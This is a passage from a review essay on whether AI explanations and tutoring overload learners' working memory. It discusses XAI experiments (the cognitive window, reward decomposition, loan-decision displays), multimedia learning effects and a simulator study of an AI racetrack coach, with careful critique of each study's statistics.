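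*Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review of this research, includes a third account, in which specific goals can help or hinder depending on how well they suit what the person is supposed to learn. In the experiments reported in *When the goal gets in the way* (2009), general goals helped some people discover a hidden rule, but among those who did not discover it, people with specific goals were faster and more accurate on difficult problems.

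For an AI tutor, the wording of a task could therefore matter as much as the number of comments on it. "Make this program run in under a second" encourages a student to try anything that might speed it up. "Find out how the running time changes as the list gets longer" directs her attention to why a dictionary is faster.

The goal-free effect supports the overload argument less than it may seem to, because the load comes from searching for a solution, and guidance can remove the search. Chen and colleagues make this point about worked examples, which show a problem with its full solution. For a beginner, the solution to "a/b = c" still has 28 elements, too many to process at once. But a student reading it can concentrate on a few at a time and ignore the rest, while a student solving the problem alone doesn't yet know which steps matter. An AI's explanation can therefore add elements to a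 student's working memory while sparing her a search that would have required even more.

### The cognitive window

Whether an explanation costs more than it saves is the subject of Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. They worked with programs that learn a game and express their strategy as logical rules, which the researchers then turned into text and pictures. They define the effect of an explanation as people's accuracy on new problems after studying examples with it, minus their accuracy after studying the examples alone. Their "cognitive window" is a conjecture with two conditions:

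1. If the rules are too complex for people to learn, the explanation does harm (effect < 0).
2. If following the rules takes as much mental work as solving the problem without them, the explanation does not help (effect ≤ 0).

To measure how hard rules are to learn, Ai and colleagues treat learning as a search through all the sets of rules that a person might consider. They put the limit for a group of people at

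B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of rules that everyone in the group can understand, m is the number of templates that a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in one rule. In the game, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so B is 32ⁿ. Two rules give 1,024 possible strategies, four give about a million and seven give about 34 billion. The formula shows how quickly the possibilities multiply with each additional rule, though presumably nobody searches through a million strategies one by one.

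For the second condition, they add up the symbols a person would have to process while applying the rules. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square. Making a move counts as 34, because it involves the board before and after. They compare the total with the processing needed to find the answer from minimal knowledge, which in this game means knowing how to move and what a win looks like.

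They tested the conjecture with the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The strategy depends on "pairs", meaning two territories a player holds from a winning set whose third territory is still free. To win in one move, a player completes a set. To win in two, the player creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one of them. To win in three, the player creates a single pair that the opponent has to block, chosen so that a win in two is still available afterwards.

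Participants chose moves in 15 positions, five of each kind, then practised on nine and saw the right answers. One group also received explanations of why the right moves worked and the wrong ones didn't. Everyone then chose moves in 15 more positions. The main comparison covered 58 crowd workers with middling scores on the first test, 29 in each group.

The explanations made no difference to wins in one move. They improved performance on wins in two (p = 0.028, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). Performance on wins in three fell after people studied the explanations (p = 0.005). The window predicts this pattern, because the rule for winning in one takes no less work than looking for the winning move, the rule for winning in two is short and saves work, and the strategy for winning in three takes seven rules. Ai and colleagues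 suggest that people learned only part of that strategy, which in a game can be worse than learning none of it.

The evidence for this pattern is limited. A strict correction for testing three kinds of position would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and at that level the harm would still be significant but the benefit would not. The same analysis in a student sample found no significant effect, but it included only nine people, two of whom had no explanations. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also found no consistent effect. The researchers attributed this to adults already knowing the game and younger pupils being overwhelmed.

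Ai and colleagues also estimated how many rules people could understand from strategies that participants in the same experiment wrote down after the test. They put the limit at two rules for crowd workers and four for students. The seven rules for winning in three exceed both limits, but the test would have been stronger if the researchers had set the limits before anyone played. They didn't measure cognitive load either, so the explanations could have done harm because they were confusing for some other reason.

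Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people to arrange fruits by weight with a balance scale in a follow-up study, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. Participants learned to merge two rows that were already in order and to sort a jumbled row. Everyone had the same training, but in different orders. Among the 79 people analysed, those who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting. The formal account resembles the one about schemas, in that someone who can already merge needs three more rules to sort by merging, instead of five. However, the sorting test always came last, so the people who had learned merging first had also practised sorting more recently.

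The explanations of merging that half the participants received had no significant effect on scores in either task. Ai and colleagues had predicted this for merging, because following their rules took no less effort than working out how to merge without them. But the explanations may have changed how people sorted. Of the 20 who learned merging first without explanations, the number using a method like merge sort, which builds longer and longer ordered rows, rose from two in training to nine in the test. Those who had the explanations moved towards quick sort, which divides the fruits into lighter and heavier groups.

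The players of the Island Game had only one goal, to win, but the formula can also be applied to several. Suppose an AI coach explains two strategies of four rules each. If people can learn the strategies separately, they face about a million possibilities for each, or roughly two million in total. If the strategies interact so closely that people have to learn all eight rules together, the number is 32⁸, or about 1.1 trillion. Like the 36 pairs in the driving example, these figures are weak evidence about actual minds, but they lead to the same prediction, that an extra goal should add far more difficulty when it changes what the other goals require.

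## Complete explanations and selective ones

If an AI leaves out whatever people can't absorb, as the cognitive window suggests it should, people have to guess at what is missing, and they may guess wrong. Researchers in explainable AI, the study of how AI systems can explain their own decisions, were debating this problem well before ChatGPT. Their experiments mostly used fixed charts or sheets of paper, so people couldn't ask questions, and mostly measured how well people understood or used a system, not whether they learned a skill. But several compared people who got one kind of explanation with people who got more or none, so they are directly relevant to what happens when people get many explanations at once.

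### Soundness and completeness

A designer can shorten an explanation by leaving parts out, or by replacing them with something simpler and less accurate. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished these using two terms borrowed from logic. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). Soundness is how accurately each part of the explanation describes the system ("nothing but the truth").

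Suppose the programming student asks why a dictionary is fast. "The program uses the name to work out where the entry should be" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out how. "The entries are in alphabetical order, as in a printed dictionary" is easier to picture but unsound, and she may later wonder why her program doesn't print the accounts in alphabetical order.

Kulesza and colleagues studied both properties with a music recommender. It searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes best matched a participant's, and picked 20 artists those listeners often played. It then chose songs with 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo, which in effect voted on whether the participant would like a song. Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs each. After every song,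 they said why they thought the system had chosen it. They had one of four sets of explanations on paper:

| Soundness and completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Confidence score | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Both medium | One tree that approximates them | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
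| Low soundness, high completeness | A single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. People with the fullest set got three of the four highest scores, and most of those with the medium set were near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest set to overload people and the medium set to be the best compromise.

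Completeness seems to have mattered more than soundness. People in the two high-completeness groups named more features that the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3). They also found the explanations more worth the effort. People who saw the real trees expressed about twice as many doubts and questions as the others, and they understood the system poorly if they had little other information. But the three people who trusted their explanations least had all seen the one-feature version. One of them couldn't see why the system kept coming back to loudness.

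One possible reason the fuller explanation was easier to understand is that the flow chart showed how the other sheets fitted together. People without it had less to take in, but they had to work out the connections for themselves. In cognitive load theory's terms, leaving out the piece that connects the others may remove one element but add a lot of extraneous load.

This study provides only limited evidence because each group had just four or five people and the analysis was qualitative. Half of each score came from remarks people made while they had the sheets available, so a fuller set also gave them more correct things to repeat. Still, the researchers had predicted overload, and the results did not support that prediction.

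In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) drew on this work to advise designers that explanations should be sound, complete and iterative, so that people can build up their understanding over repeated use, but should not overwhelm. They built a prototype in which the system explains each prediction and the user explains corrections back. It increased people's understanding by 52% compared with a traditional learning system, and people corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. Because the traditional system gave no explanations, the comparison can't show how complete an explanation can be before it overwhelms people.

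### Splitting an agent's value into parts

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tried to follow these principles and found evidence for both sides. They built a game in which an AI agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants. Each turn, the agent must attack an object in one of the quadrants, such as an enemy fort or a friendly town. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends are damaged. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

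The agent had trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In 30,000 practice games it learned to estimate Q(s,a), the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Each action's estimate is a single number, so comparing them shows which action the agent favours and by how much, but not why.

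Reward decomposition is a way of recovering the reasons. The designers sort rewards into types, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each type, c. Its overall estimate is their sum:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

This game had six types of reward, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three targets: enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacking a large enemy fort has a value of 120 and attacking a small one has a value of 115. The totals show only a slight preference. But if the viewer is shown that the large fort scores 160 for harm to enemies and −40 for harm to friends, while the small one scores 125 and −10, the viewer can see that the agent is accepting more danger to its friends in return for more points.

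The parts add up because the agent learns them all from the same experience. After each action, the training program updates each part separately:

new Q_c(s,a) = old Q_c(s,a) + α × (R_c + γ × Q_c(s′,a′) − old Q_c(s,a))

R_c is the reward of type c the agent has just received, s′ is the next situation, and a′ is the action it takes there. The learning rate α, here 0.1, has the same role as in the equation Molinaro and Collins used for people. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes a reward count for 10% less with each step of delay. All six updates use the same next action, which depends on the total and not on any one part, so adding the six equations gives the ordinary update for Q(s,a).

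Anderson and colleagues showed the parts as bars. With six types of reward and four possible actions, the screen had 24 bars. They also made saliency maps, which show what in the situation influenced an estimate. The software makes each map by changing one property of an object, such as turning an enemy into a friend or altering the object's health by 30%, and recalculating the estimate. The more the estimate changes, the brighter the object appears. Each bar had five maps, covering health, size, whether an object was a friend or an enemy, whether it was a city or a fort, and the presence of a tank.

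The bars show what the agent predicts it will gain or lose, and the maps show what it is responding to. Together they cover all of the agent's inputs and outputs, so Anderson and colleagues considered them complete.

### Better descriptions, worse predictions

The experiment had 124 participants from Oregon State University, none of whom was studying computer science or had taken a course in AI. For each of 14 decisions by the agent, they first saw only the game board, predicted what the agent would attack and gave their reasons. Then they saw what it did. One group also saw the reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions.

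The researchers marked these descriptions against four basic ideas, worth 25% each, with small bonuses and deductions for finer points. Two of the ideas were that the agent tries to maximise its score and that it prefers large, healthy targets. Only the group that had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005).

That comparison doesn't establish that showing both explanations together was better than showing the bars alone. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did clearly better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). Saliency maps had a weaker advantage, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.086).

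The two explanations seemed to teach different things. During training, the agent had sometimes acted at random and attacked its own side. It no longer acted at random, but its estimates still included penalties for such accidents, so the bars could show a large expected loss from harming friends even when it attacked an enemy. Only eight people noticed this flaw, and all of them had seen the bars. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen the maps. Someone who saw only one explanation would have been less likely to notice both.

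The predictions look much worse for the complete version. At decision points 6, 9 and 11, people with both explanations were the least accurate of the four groups, and the control group was the most accurate. People with both also took longer. Anderson and colleagues estimated how long they should have taken by starting with the control group's time and adding the extra time that each explanation cost the people who saw it alone:

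expected time = control + (maps − control) + (bars − control)

The group with both explanations exceeded this estimate at every decision point. Its members also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One member complained that finding the main factor in the agent's moves was "confusing all around". Anderson and colleagues concluded that these people had too much information to cope with.

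### Knowing more and predicting worse

People could describe the agent best and still predict it worst because the two tasks require different knowledge. A description earns marks for each true idea it includes, but to predict a move, a person has to know which idea decides that particular case. A participant might correctly write that the agent's moves depend on its own health, its friends and the size of its targets, yet not know what it does when these factors favor different moves.

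At decision point 6, for example, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. A participant in the control group predicted this, reasoning that the agent would go for the weakest enemy. A participant who had seen both explanations thought about the agent's own health, then about friends and enemies, added that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points), and chose the wrong target. The marking scheme for the descriptions counted a preference for healthier enemies as correct, so the second participant went wrong partly by applying a generally true rule to an exception. The control participant's correct prediction relied on a rule that is generally false.

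This could happen without any overload. A person who has learned a general rule will do worse on its exceptions than someone who hasn't, even if the learner has capacity to spare. Similarly, Ai and colleagues suspected that learning part of a strategy in the Island Game was worse than learning none of it.

The three decision points also call for caution because Anderson and colleagues picked them out after seeing the results. If the explanations made no difference and the four groups finished in random order each time, the group with both explanations would come last, and the control group first, at one decision point in twelve. In 14 decisions, this would happen three or more times with a probability of about one in ten (treating the decisions as independent, which they weren't quite). That isn't strong evidence of a pattern, especially as the researchers might have remarked on many other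 patterns. People with both explanations were the most accurate group at decision points 10 and 12, though they still did no better than someone guessing among the four targets.

The evidence on time is more consistent, but it has a flaw that became clear in a longer paper on the same 124 people. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) explains that the group with only saliency maps saw one row of them, while the group with both explanations had four. The sum used to estimate the second group's time therefore left out up to three rows. Suppose the control group took three minutes, the map group four and the bar group five. The expected time for the group with both is six minutes if people read one row of maps, but nine if they read all four at a minute each. If they actually took seven, they were slower than the first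 estimate and faster than the second. Anderson and colleagues plotted estimates for one to four rows and describe the lowest as a lower bound. Because nobody tracked where people looked, it is not known which estimate is right.

The longer paper also reports NASA-TLX workload ratings. People who saw reward bars, with or without maps, reported more mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007). People with both explanations felt more pressed for time than the sum of the separate effects would predict (p = 0.015). But that sum, too, accounts for only one row of maps, so it remains unclear whether combining the explanations added time pressure beyond their separate effects.

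Running out of time is perhaps the clearest sign of trouble, but it happened only 17 times in that group. About 30 people made 14 decisions each, so the timeouts affected about 4% of their decisions. If overload caused the rest of their poor predictions, they still finished in time despite it.

Some of what participants wrote suggests that they limited their own cognitive load. Many predicted a move by imagining how the agent would explain it. When people with both explanations did this, 91% of their imagined explanations involved only the reward bars, and just two people ever combined bars with maps. Bars may also have distracted people from the game. The group with bars alone referred to the current state of the board significantly less often than the others did, even though participants could see only the board when making predictions. An explanation can draw attention away from something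 more useful even when it doesn't overload anyone.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that people need different explanations in different situations, and suggested letting them ask for more. That conclusion seems safer than saying that two explanations are too many. To test for overload, they would have had to give both groups the same maps and state in advance which decisions extra information should make worse.

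### Simple explanations in other experiments

When asked to judge explanations, people tend to favour simple ones. In *Explanations that backfire*, Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022) had 573 people judge an AI that either set priorities for medical treatment or predicted which offenders would reoffend. Participants received either no explanation or an opaque, simple or detailed one. As the researchers had predicted, opaque explanations lowered trust and understanding. Unexpectedly, simple explanations had stronger effects on both than detailed ones. The amount of detail made no difference to how fair the AI seemed.

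Ferguson and colleagues discuss this result in terms of information overload, but it could also arise because a short explanation leaves people with fewer things to question. Someone who reads that an AI ranks patients "by urgency" may feel they understand it, while someone who reads how it weighs age against blood pressure may realise they don't, and trust it less for good reason. The judgements aren't enough to separate these possibilities, because people can feel they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do.

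Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, measured performance as well as ratings. He recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246. Each student judged from chest X-rays whether the patient had Covid-19, once without an AI explanation and once with each of five kinds of explanation. After each X-ray, they rated their mental effort from one to seven.

Every kind of explanation reduced effort. Without one, the median effort rating was 6, and students took 73 seconds on average and got 49% right, about as many as by guessing. When the AI marked the area of the X-ray that mattered to its classification, median effort fell to 2 and average time to 35 seconds, and accuracy rose to 87%. A general account of how the AI worked helped much less, with a median effort of 5 and 55% correct, even though it carries the most information.

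These results suggest that explanations don't always add load. The students had to reach a decision with or without an explanation, and a marked area spared them a search, much as a worked example does. The results also favour selective explanations over general ones, but not necessarily because they are shorter. An outline on a patient's X-ray is more useful for diagnosing that patient than an overview of the AI, however short the overview is. Herm suspects that students relied too much on the easiest explanations, and he didn't test whether they would notice when the AI was wrong.

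Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied that problem with an AI that predicts house prices. In a 2017 version of their work, people found it harder to predict the AI's output when its explanation was longer or its workings were hidden, according to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). But in the version published in 2021, people who could see how the model worked were worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes than people who saw only its output. The researchers tentatively blamed information overload, again after seeing the result. The details of the model may have distracted people from the odd feature of a house that should have made them doubt the price, as the reward bars seem to have distracted people from the game board.

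None of these three studies measured learning. Ferguson and colleagues collected judgements, Herm tested students while the explanation was in front of them, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied how people use a model's predictions. The tank experiment came closer, because participants predicted each move before seeing the explanation for it and so had to use what they had learned from earlier explanations. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions, so by that measure there was little learning for overload to reduce. The written descriptions at the end show that people learned something, but only about one agent in one game, and within the same two hours. Kulesza and colleagues' 2013 questionnaire had similar limits.

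### Several kinds of AI information at once

Many decision aids now show a prediction, a confidence score and an explanation side by side. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested such displays with 288 people who decided whether to approve loans. One group saw only the applicant's details, 11 in all. A second also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw all this plus one style of explanation:

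- three similar applicants and what the AI predicted for them;
- a bar chart of how much each detail counted for or against the loan;
- an if-then rule that covered the case;
- three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have changed the AI's prediction.

Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided on eight more without it. After each of the second eight, they rated its difficulty from one to seven.

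Adding an explanation made less difference than advocates of complete or selective explanations might expect. Cau and Spano had predicted that the bar chart would produce the most accurate decisions, but its advantage (p = 0.035) did not meet their strict significance threshold of 0.01. Counterfactuals came closer, at p = 0.015, but also missed it. In a later analysis, counterfactuals were associated with lower ratings of difficulty when the AI's prediction was correct, though people found them harder to understand than the bar chart.

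The counterfactuals and the similar applicants looked almost identical. Both were tables of three loan applications with the differences highlighted, so they put about the same amount on the screen. Yet the similar applicants had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or difficulty. The comparison was not planned, but it suggests that what a table lets people work out matters more than how many cells it has. *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024) reports a consistent result from an experiment with 69 people. When researchers revised a prototype's explanations to suit different styles of problem-solving, people engaged with them more and understood the AI significantly better.

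Cau and Spano's study can't show whether the fuller displays overloaded anyone. They report no overall comparison of difficulty between the six groups, and each group saw at most one style of explanation. They also didn't test whether people got better at judging loans on their own, because the AI's information stayed on the screen throughout.

Their results do show that difficulty ratings reveal little about the quality of a decision. By design, the AI was wrong about three of the eight loans. It recommended approving one of these with high confidence, and only 15% of people correctly refused. People rated the difficulty of that loan at 3.3 on average, compared with 3.1 for the loan they judged most accurately, which 90% got right. High confidence made decisions feel easier and made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. A designer who simplified the display until difficulty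 ratings fell could therefore end up with users who find decisions easy but get them wrong.

Cau and Spano recommend combining several styles of explanation so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose a method for choosing complementary pairs. They are concerned that people infer things that aren't in the explanation. For instance, a loan applicant who sees on a bar chart that her income counted against her may conclude that a higher income would have got the loan approved, when no realistic income would have been enough. A counterfactual next to the chart could correct this, but only if she compared the two, which means holding parts of both in mind at once.

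## Spoken, written and pictured guidance

The loan applicant has to work out which parts of a bar chart and a counterfactual correspond before she can learn anything from comparing them. The way guidance is presented can therefore put a heavy load on working memory even when all of its content is useful. Cognitive load theorists have described several ways this happens, mostly based on experiments in geometry, science and trade training. Designers of AI tutors face the same choices between text, pictures and speech.

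### Information in two places

People learn less when they have to combine information from separate places than when the same information is presented together, which is called the split-attention effect. Tarmizi and Sweller first reported it in 1988, in research on worked examples in geometry. These examples usually have a diagram with the solution steps listed below it. A step about two equal angles makes no sense without the diagram, and the diagram alone doesn't show the solution, so the student has to remember the step while she looks for the angles. Writing each step next to the angles it describes saves her the search.

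The programming student has the same problem if she reads in a chat window that the condition in line 14 leaves out the last account, while her code is open in another. A comment beside line 14 would add less extraneous load. Separation in time can do similar harm. Mayer and Anderson found in 1992 that people learned more from an animation when its narration accompanied it than when one followed the other.

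Noetel, Griffith and colleagues (2021), in *Multimedia Design for Learning*, combined 29 reviews of research on teaching with words and pictures, covering 1,189 studies. One of these reviews, with 58 comparisons, found that integrated layouts, which place text next to the part of the picture it describes, had an advantage of 0.63 standard deviations. This is a large effect for a small change in layout. An older review found a larger advantage for complex materials (0.78) than for simple ones (0.28). Cognitive load theory predicts this difference, because searching between text and picture should do the most harm when the material itself leaves learners little mental capacity to spare.

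Direct measurements of load support the theory less well. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, accepted that integrated layouts help but found the reason unclear. Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?* that most studies that measured load had failed to confirm that split layouts raise extraneous load. They gave 146 university students a split or an integrated layout, in a large or a small size. Neither layout nor size affected what the students remembered or understood, or how they rated extraneous load. This one result doesn't outweigh dozens of positive ones, but it suggests that the benefit of integrated layouts depends on conditions nobody has fully identified.

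### The same information twice

Moving text into a diagram helps only if the learner needs both the text and the diagram. The redundancy effect is that people learn less when they get the same information in two forms, each of which they could understand alone. In 1991, Chandler and Sweller found that people learned more from a diagram of blood flowing through the heart, lungs and body than from the same diagram with sentences describing the flow. Sweller and colleagues explain that learners have to work to relate the two sources before they discover that one adds nothing. The remedy is to delete one of the sources.

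An AI assistant could cause the same problem by correcting the student's loop and then describing each corrected line in prose. The prose is redundant for an experienced programmer, but a beginner who can't yet read the code may need it.

The best meta-analytic estimate contradicts the prediction, but it covers a narrower case, in which people hear words and also see them in writing. Noetel and colleagues report a review of 57 comparisons in which getting both forms improved learning slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations. Adding text to speech helped, but adding speech to text did not. Some of the largest benefits in their collection came from captions on second-language videos, which improved comprehension by 0.99 standard deviations. People who miss a spoken word can look at the caption, so captions are less redundant than they seem. These estimates don't cover Chandler and Sweller's case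 of a diagram with a written description, so they narrow the range of cases where the redundancy effect applies but don't refute it.

### Eye and ear

The modality effect is that people learn more from a picture with spoken words than from the same picture with written words. The usual explanation draws on Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, which has one store for speech, another for images, and a central part that coordinates them. A reader has to see both the text and the diagram, while a listener can look at the diagram during the explanation. On this account, speech makes more working memory capacity available for the lesson without changing the lesson's load. The stores are only partly separate, since readers also turn written words into inner speech.

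In *Reducing Cognitive Load by Mixing Auditory and Visual Presentation Modes*, Mousavi, Low and Sweller (1995) showed students a geometry diagram with accompanying statements, which the students either read or heard. All six experiments supported combining the diagram with speech.

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1999), in *Managing Split-attention and Redundancy in Multimedia Instruction*, tested modality and redundancy together by teaching 34 first-year trade apprentices to read a diagram. It showed whether a mixture of tin and lead is solid, soft or liquid at a given temperature, which matters when choosing solder. The apprentices received explanations in writing, speech or both. Speech alone worked better than writing alone, but combining them did not. Kalyuga and colleagues attributed this to the redundant text, and the apprentices' ratings of mental load were consistent with that explanation.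 With only 11 or 12 people in each group, the experiment is weak evidence against the small average benefit of using both.

Whether speech helps also depends on the picture. *When Auditory Presentations Should and Should not be a Component of Multimedia Instruction* (Leahy, Chandler and Sweller, 2003) reports experiments in which spoken words worked better than written ones when learners could understand neither the words nor the visual material alone. Kalyuga and colleagues describe a 1997 study in which primary-school children learned geometry on a computer. When the children had to search a complicated diagram for the part being discussed, speech helped only if that part flashed on the screen.

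Estimates of the modality effect vary widely. One review in Noetel and colleagues' collection, with 43 comparisons, estimated it at 0.76 standard deviations on tests of how well people could apply what they had learned. A later review with 86 comparisons corrected for journals' preference for positive results and found only a small effect. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research*, which covers 181 of his studies, found that modality was among the largest effects, though his effects generally shrank slightly over the years.

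Whether learners control the pace may matter more than the average advantage of speech. In both reviews of modality, that advantage disappeared when learners could set their own pace. The apprentices, however, controlled the pace and still learned more from speech. Still, a student reading comments on her program can usually stop and reread them, so the modality effect is little reason to have them read aloud.

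A driver can't stop to read in the middle of a corner. Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory covers such situations, where people do several things at once. Wickens proposed that sight and hearing draw on partly separate resources, so two tasks interfere less if one is visual and the other auditory. A driver watching the road should therefore cope better with a spoken instruction than with a written one. The theory also separates spatial from verbal processing, which complicates this prediction, because a driver who hears "Move to the left edge" still needs spatial processing to work out where to go.

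### Words that disappear

Unlike written text, speech disappears as it is heard. People learn less when information disappears before they have finished with it, because they must remember the earlier parts while taking in the later ones. This is called the transient-information effect. In *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information on the modality effect* (2015), Leahy and Sweller had people learn to interpret a contour map. When the explanations were long, those who heard them did worse than those who read them, the reverse of the usual modality effect.

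If the programming student hears all four comments in a row through an assistant's voice mode, she may have forgotten which end of the loop was wrong by the time the assistant mentions the printed passwords.

Noetel and colleagues' collection has no estimate for transience itself. The closest is for segmenting, or dividing a long lesson into shorter pieces that learners go through at their own pace. Across 56 comparisons, segmenting improved memory by 0.32 standard deviations and the ability to apply the material by 0.36. But pauses give learners more time and also reduce how much they must remember at once, so these figures can't isolate how much disappearing words harm learning.

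The other evidence on pace is ambiguous in the same way. Noetel and colleagues found that good design mattered more when learners could not control the pace, as in a lecture, than when they could. Overload would produce this result, because a learner who can pause can avoid holding too much in mind, but so would poor layouts that simply took longer to read. Measurements of load could help separate these explanations, but they are scarce. The collection's overall estimate for learning rests on 808 effects, and its estimate for load on 68.

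### An AI coach on a racetrack

*Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024) compared spoken and visual guidance from an AI driving coach. The 41 participants had held a driving licence for at least five years but were new to racetrack driving. They used a simulator with a full car cabin that moved, a wraparound screen, and an accurate copy of Thunderhill Raceway in California.

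The main skill was following the racing line, the fastest path around the track. It often runs along the edge of the track, which feels wrong to people used to staying in the middle of a lane. An AI agent trained by reinforcement learning to drive the track supplied the ideal line. The researchers based the coach's explanations on instructions from four human experts and had a computer voice read them aloud. Everyone in a group therefore got the same guidance, and nobody could ask questions.

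Each participant drove a practice lap and then a lap as fast as they could. They then sat in the simulator while the AI drove four laps. It drove the first and last at full speed with no explanations. It drove the middle two more slowly, and the coach gave its explanations once during each, for about eight minutes of instruction in all. Afterwards the participants drove another practice lap and another fast one, without the coach.

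The researchers divided the guidance into "what" and "why". The "what" told people where the car should be, for example at the left edge of the track. The "why" gave the reason, such as that moving left widens the next turn and preserves momentum. These reasons also covered handling, speed and acceleration, so they introduced further goals. There were four groups:

- a control group watched the laps without explanations;
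- a position-only group heard the spoken "what";
- an all-speech group heard the spoken "what" and the spoken "why";
- a projected-line group saw the racing line in green on the track and heard the same spoken "why".

Kaufman and colleagues expected watching to prevent overload, because participants could listen without driving. They then compared each group's improvement with the control group's. Workload is the average NASA-TLX score straight after watching, and a higher score means more load.

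| Group | People | Closeness to the racing line, compared with control | Speed and acceleration, compared with control | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10 | – | – | 13.1 |
| Position only | 10 | Improved more | Improved less | 14.0 |
| All speech | 11 | No significant difference | No significant difference | 14.2 |
| Projected line | 10 | Improved more | No significant difference | 11.9 |

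The control group ended up further from the racing line than it had started, while all three groups with explanations moved closer on average. Relative to the control group's change, the position-only and projected-line groups each moved about 0.3 metres closer to the line. But the position-only group's top speed rose by 9 miles per hour less than the control group's, and its acceleration also improved less. Its lap times seemed to improve by about ten seconds less too, though this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.08).

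The interviews suggested a reason for the all-speech group's weaker result. Its members called the amount of information "overwhelming" and "a lot", and said it was hard to follow both the reasons and the instructions, even though the two never played at the same time. They still wanted to learn about all the topics, but from shorter explanations. People in the projected-line group heard the same reasons and didn't report feeling overwhelmed.

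Kaufman and colleagues concluded that the all-speech group was probably overloaded. In their account, listeners had to turn vague instructions into positions on the track, and the reasons then added more than they could handle. People who saw the projected line didn't have to work out the positions, so they had capacity left for the reasons. If they are right, people can learn about several goals at once without being overloaded, but only when the guidance is presented well enough.

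### Was the all-speech group overloaded?

Kaufman and colleagues tested the all-speech group and the projected-line group separately against the control group, but report no direct comparison between the two. The experiment therefore didn't establish that the all-speech group learned the racing line less well. Two groups can improve by almost the same amount even when only one group's result is significant.

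Judging by the published figures, the projected-line and all-speech groups could have differed only slightly. The projected-line group gained 0.3 metres with a t-value of 2.0. A t-value is an effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance variation), so the standard error was about 0.15 metres. If the all-speech group had gained 0.2 metres with the same standard error, its t-value would have been 1.3, well short of significance, yet the two groups would have differed by only 0.1 metres, less than one standard error. The projected-line result was itself only just significant, since the threshold in that analysis was about 2.03, which also rounds to 2.0. With ten or eleven people per group, one or two unusual drivers could have changed which results were significant.

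The workload scores don't confirm overload either. The all-speech group had the highest average and the projected-line group the lowest, as the interviews would suggest, but the differences were not significant. Kaufman and colleagues give 5.7 and 5.4 as the standard errors of these two averages, but the figures look more like standard deviations, which measure how much individuals vary. Even if they are, the difference of 2.3 points has a standard error of about 2.4. If the true difference were 2.3, an experiment would need around 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

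A comparison within the spoken groups fits the overload account less well. The all-speech and position-only groups heard the same "what", but only the all-speech group also heard reasons. If the reasons had pushed people past their capacity, that group should have reported a noticeably higher workload, but the two groups' scores differed by only 0.2 points. Even at this similar workload, the position-only group moved significantly closer to the racing line than the control group did.

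Speed is a plausible alternative to overload as an explanation, because slower drivers can follow a line more easily. The position-only group heard nothing about speed and sped up less, which may have helped them stay on the line. The all-speech group also heard about speed and acceleration, so they may have given up some accuracy to go faster. Speed can't be the whole explanation, though, because the projected-line group heard the same reasons and moved closer to the line without a significant loss of speed.

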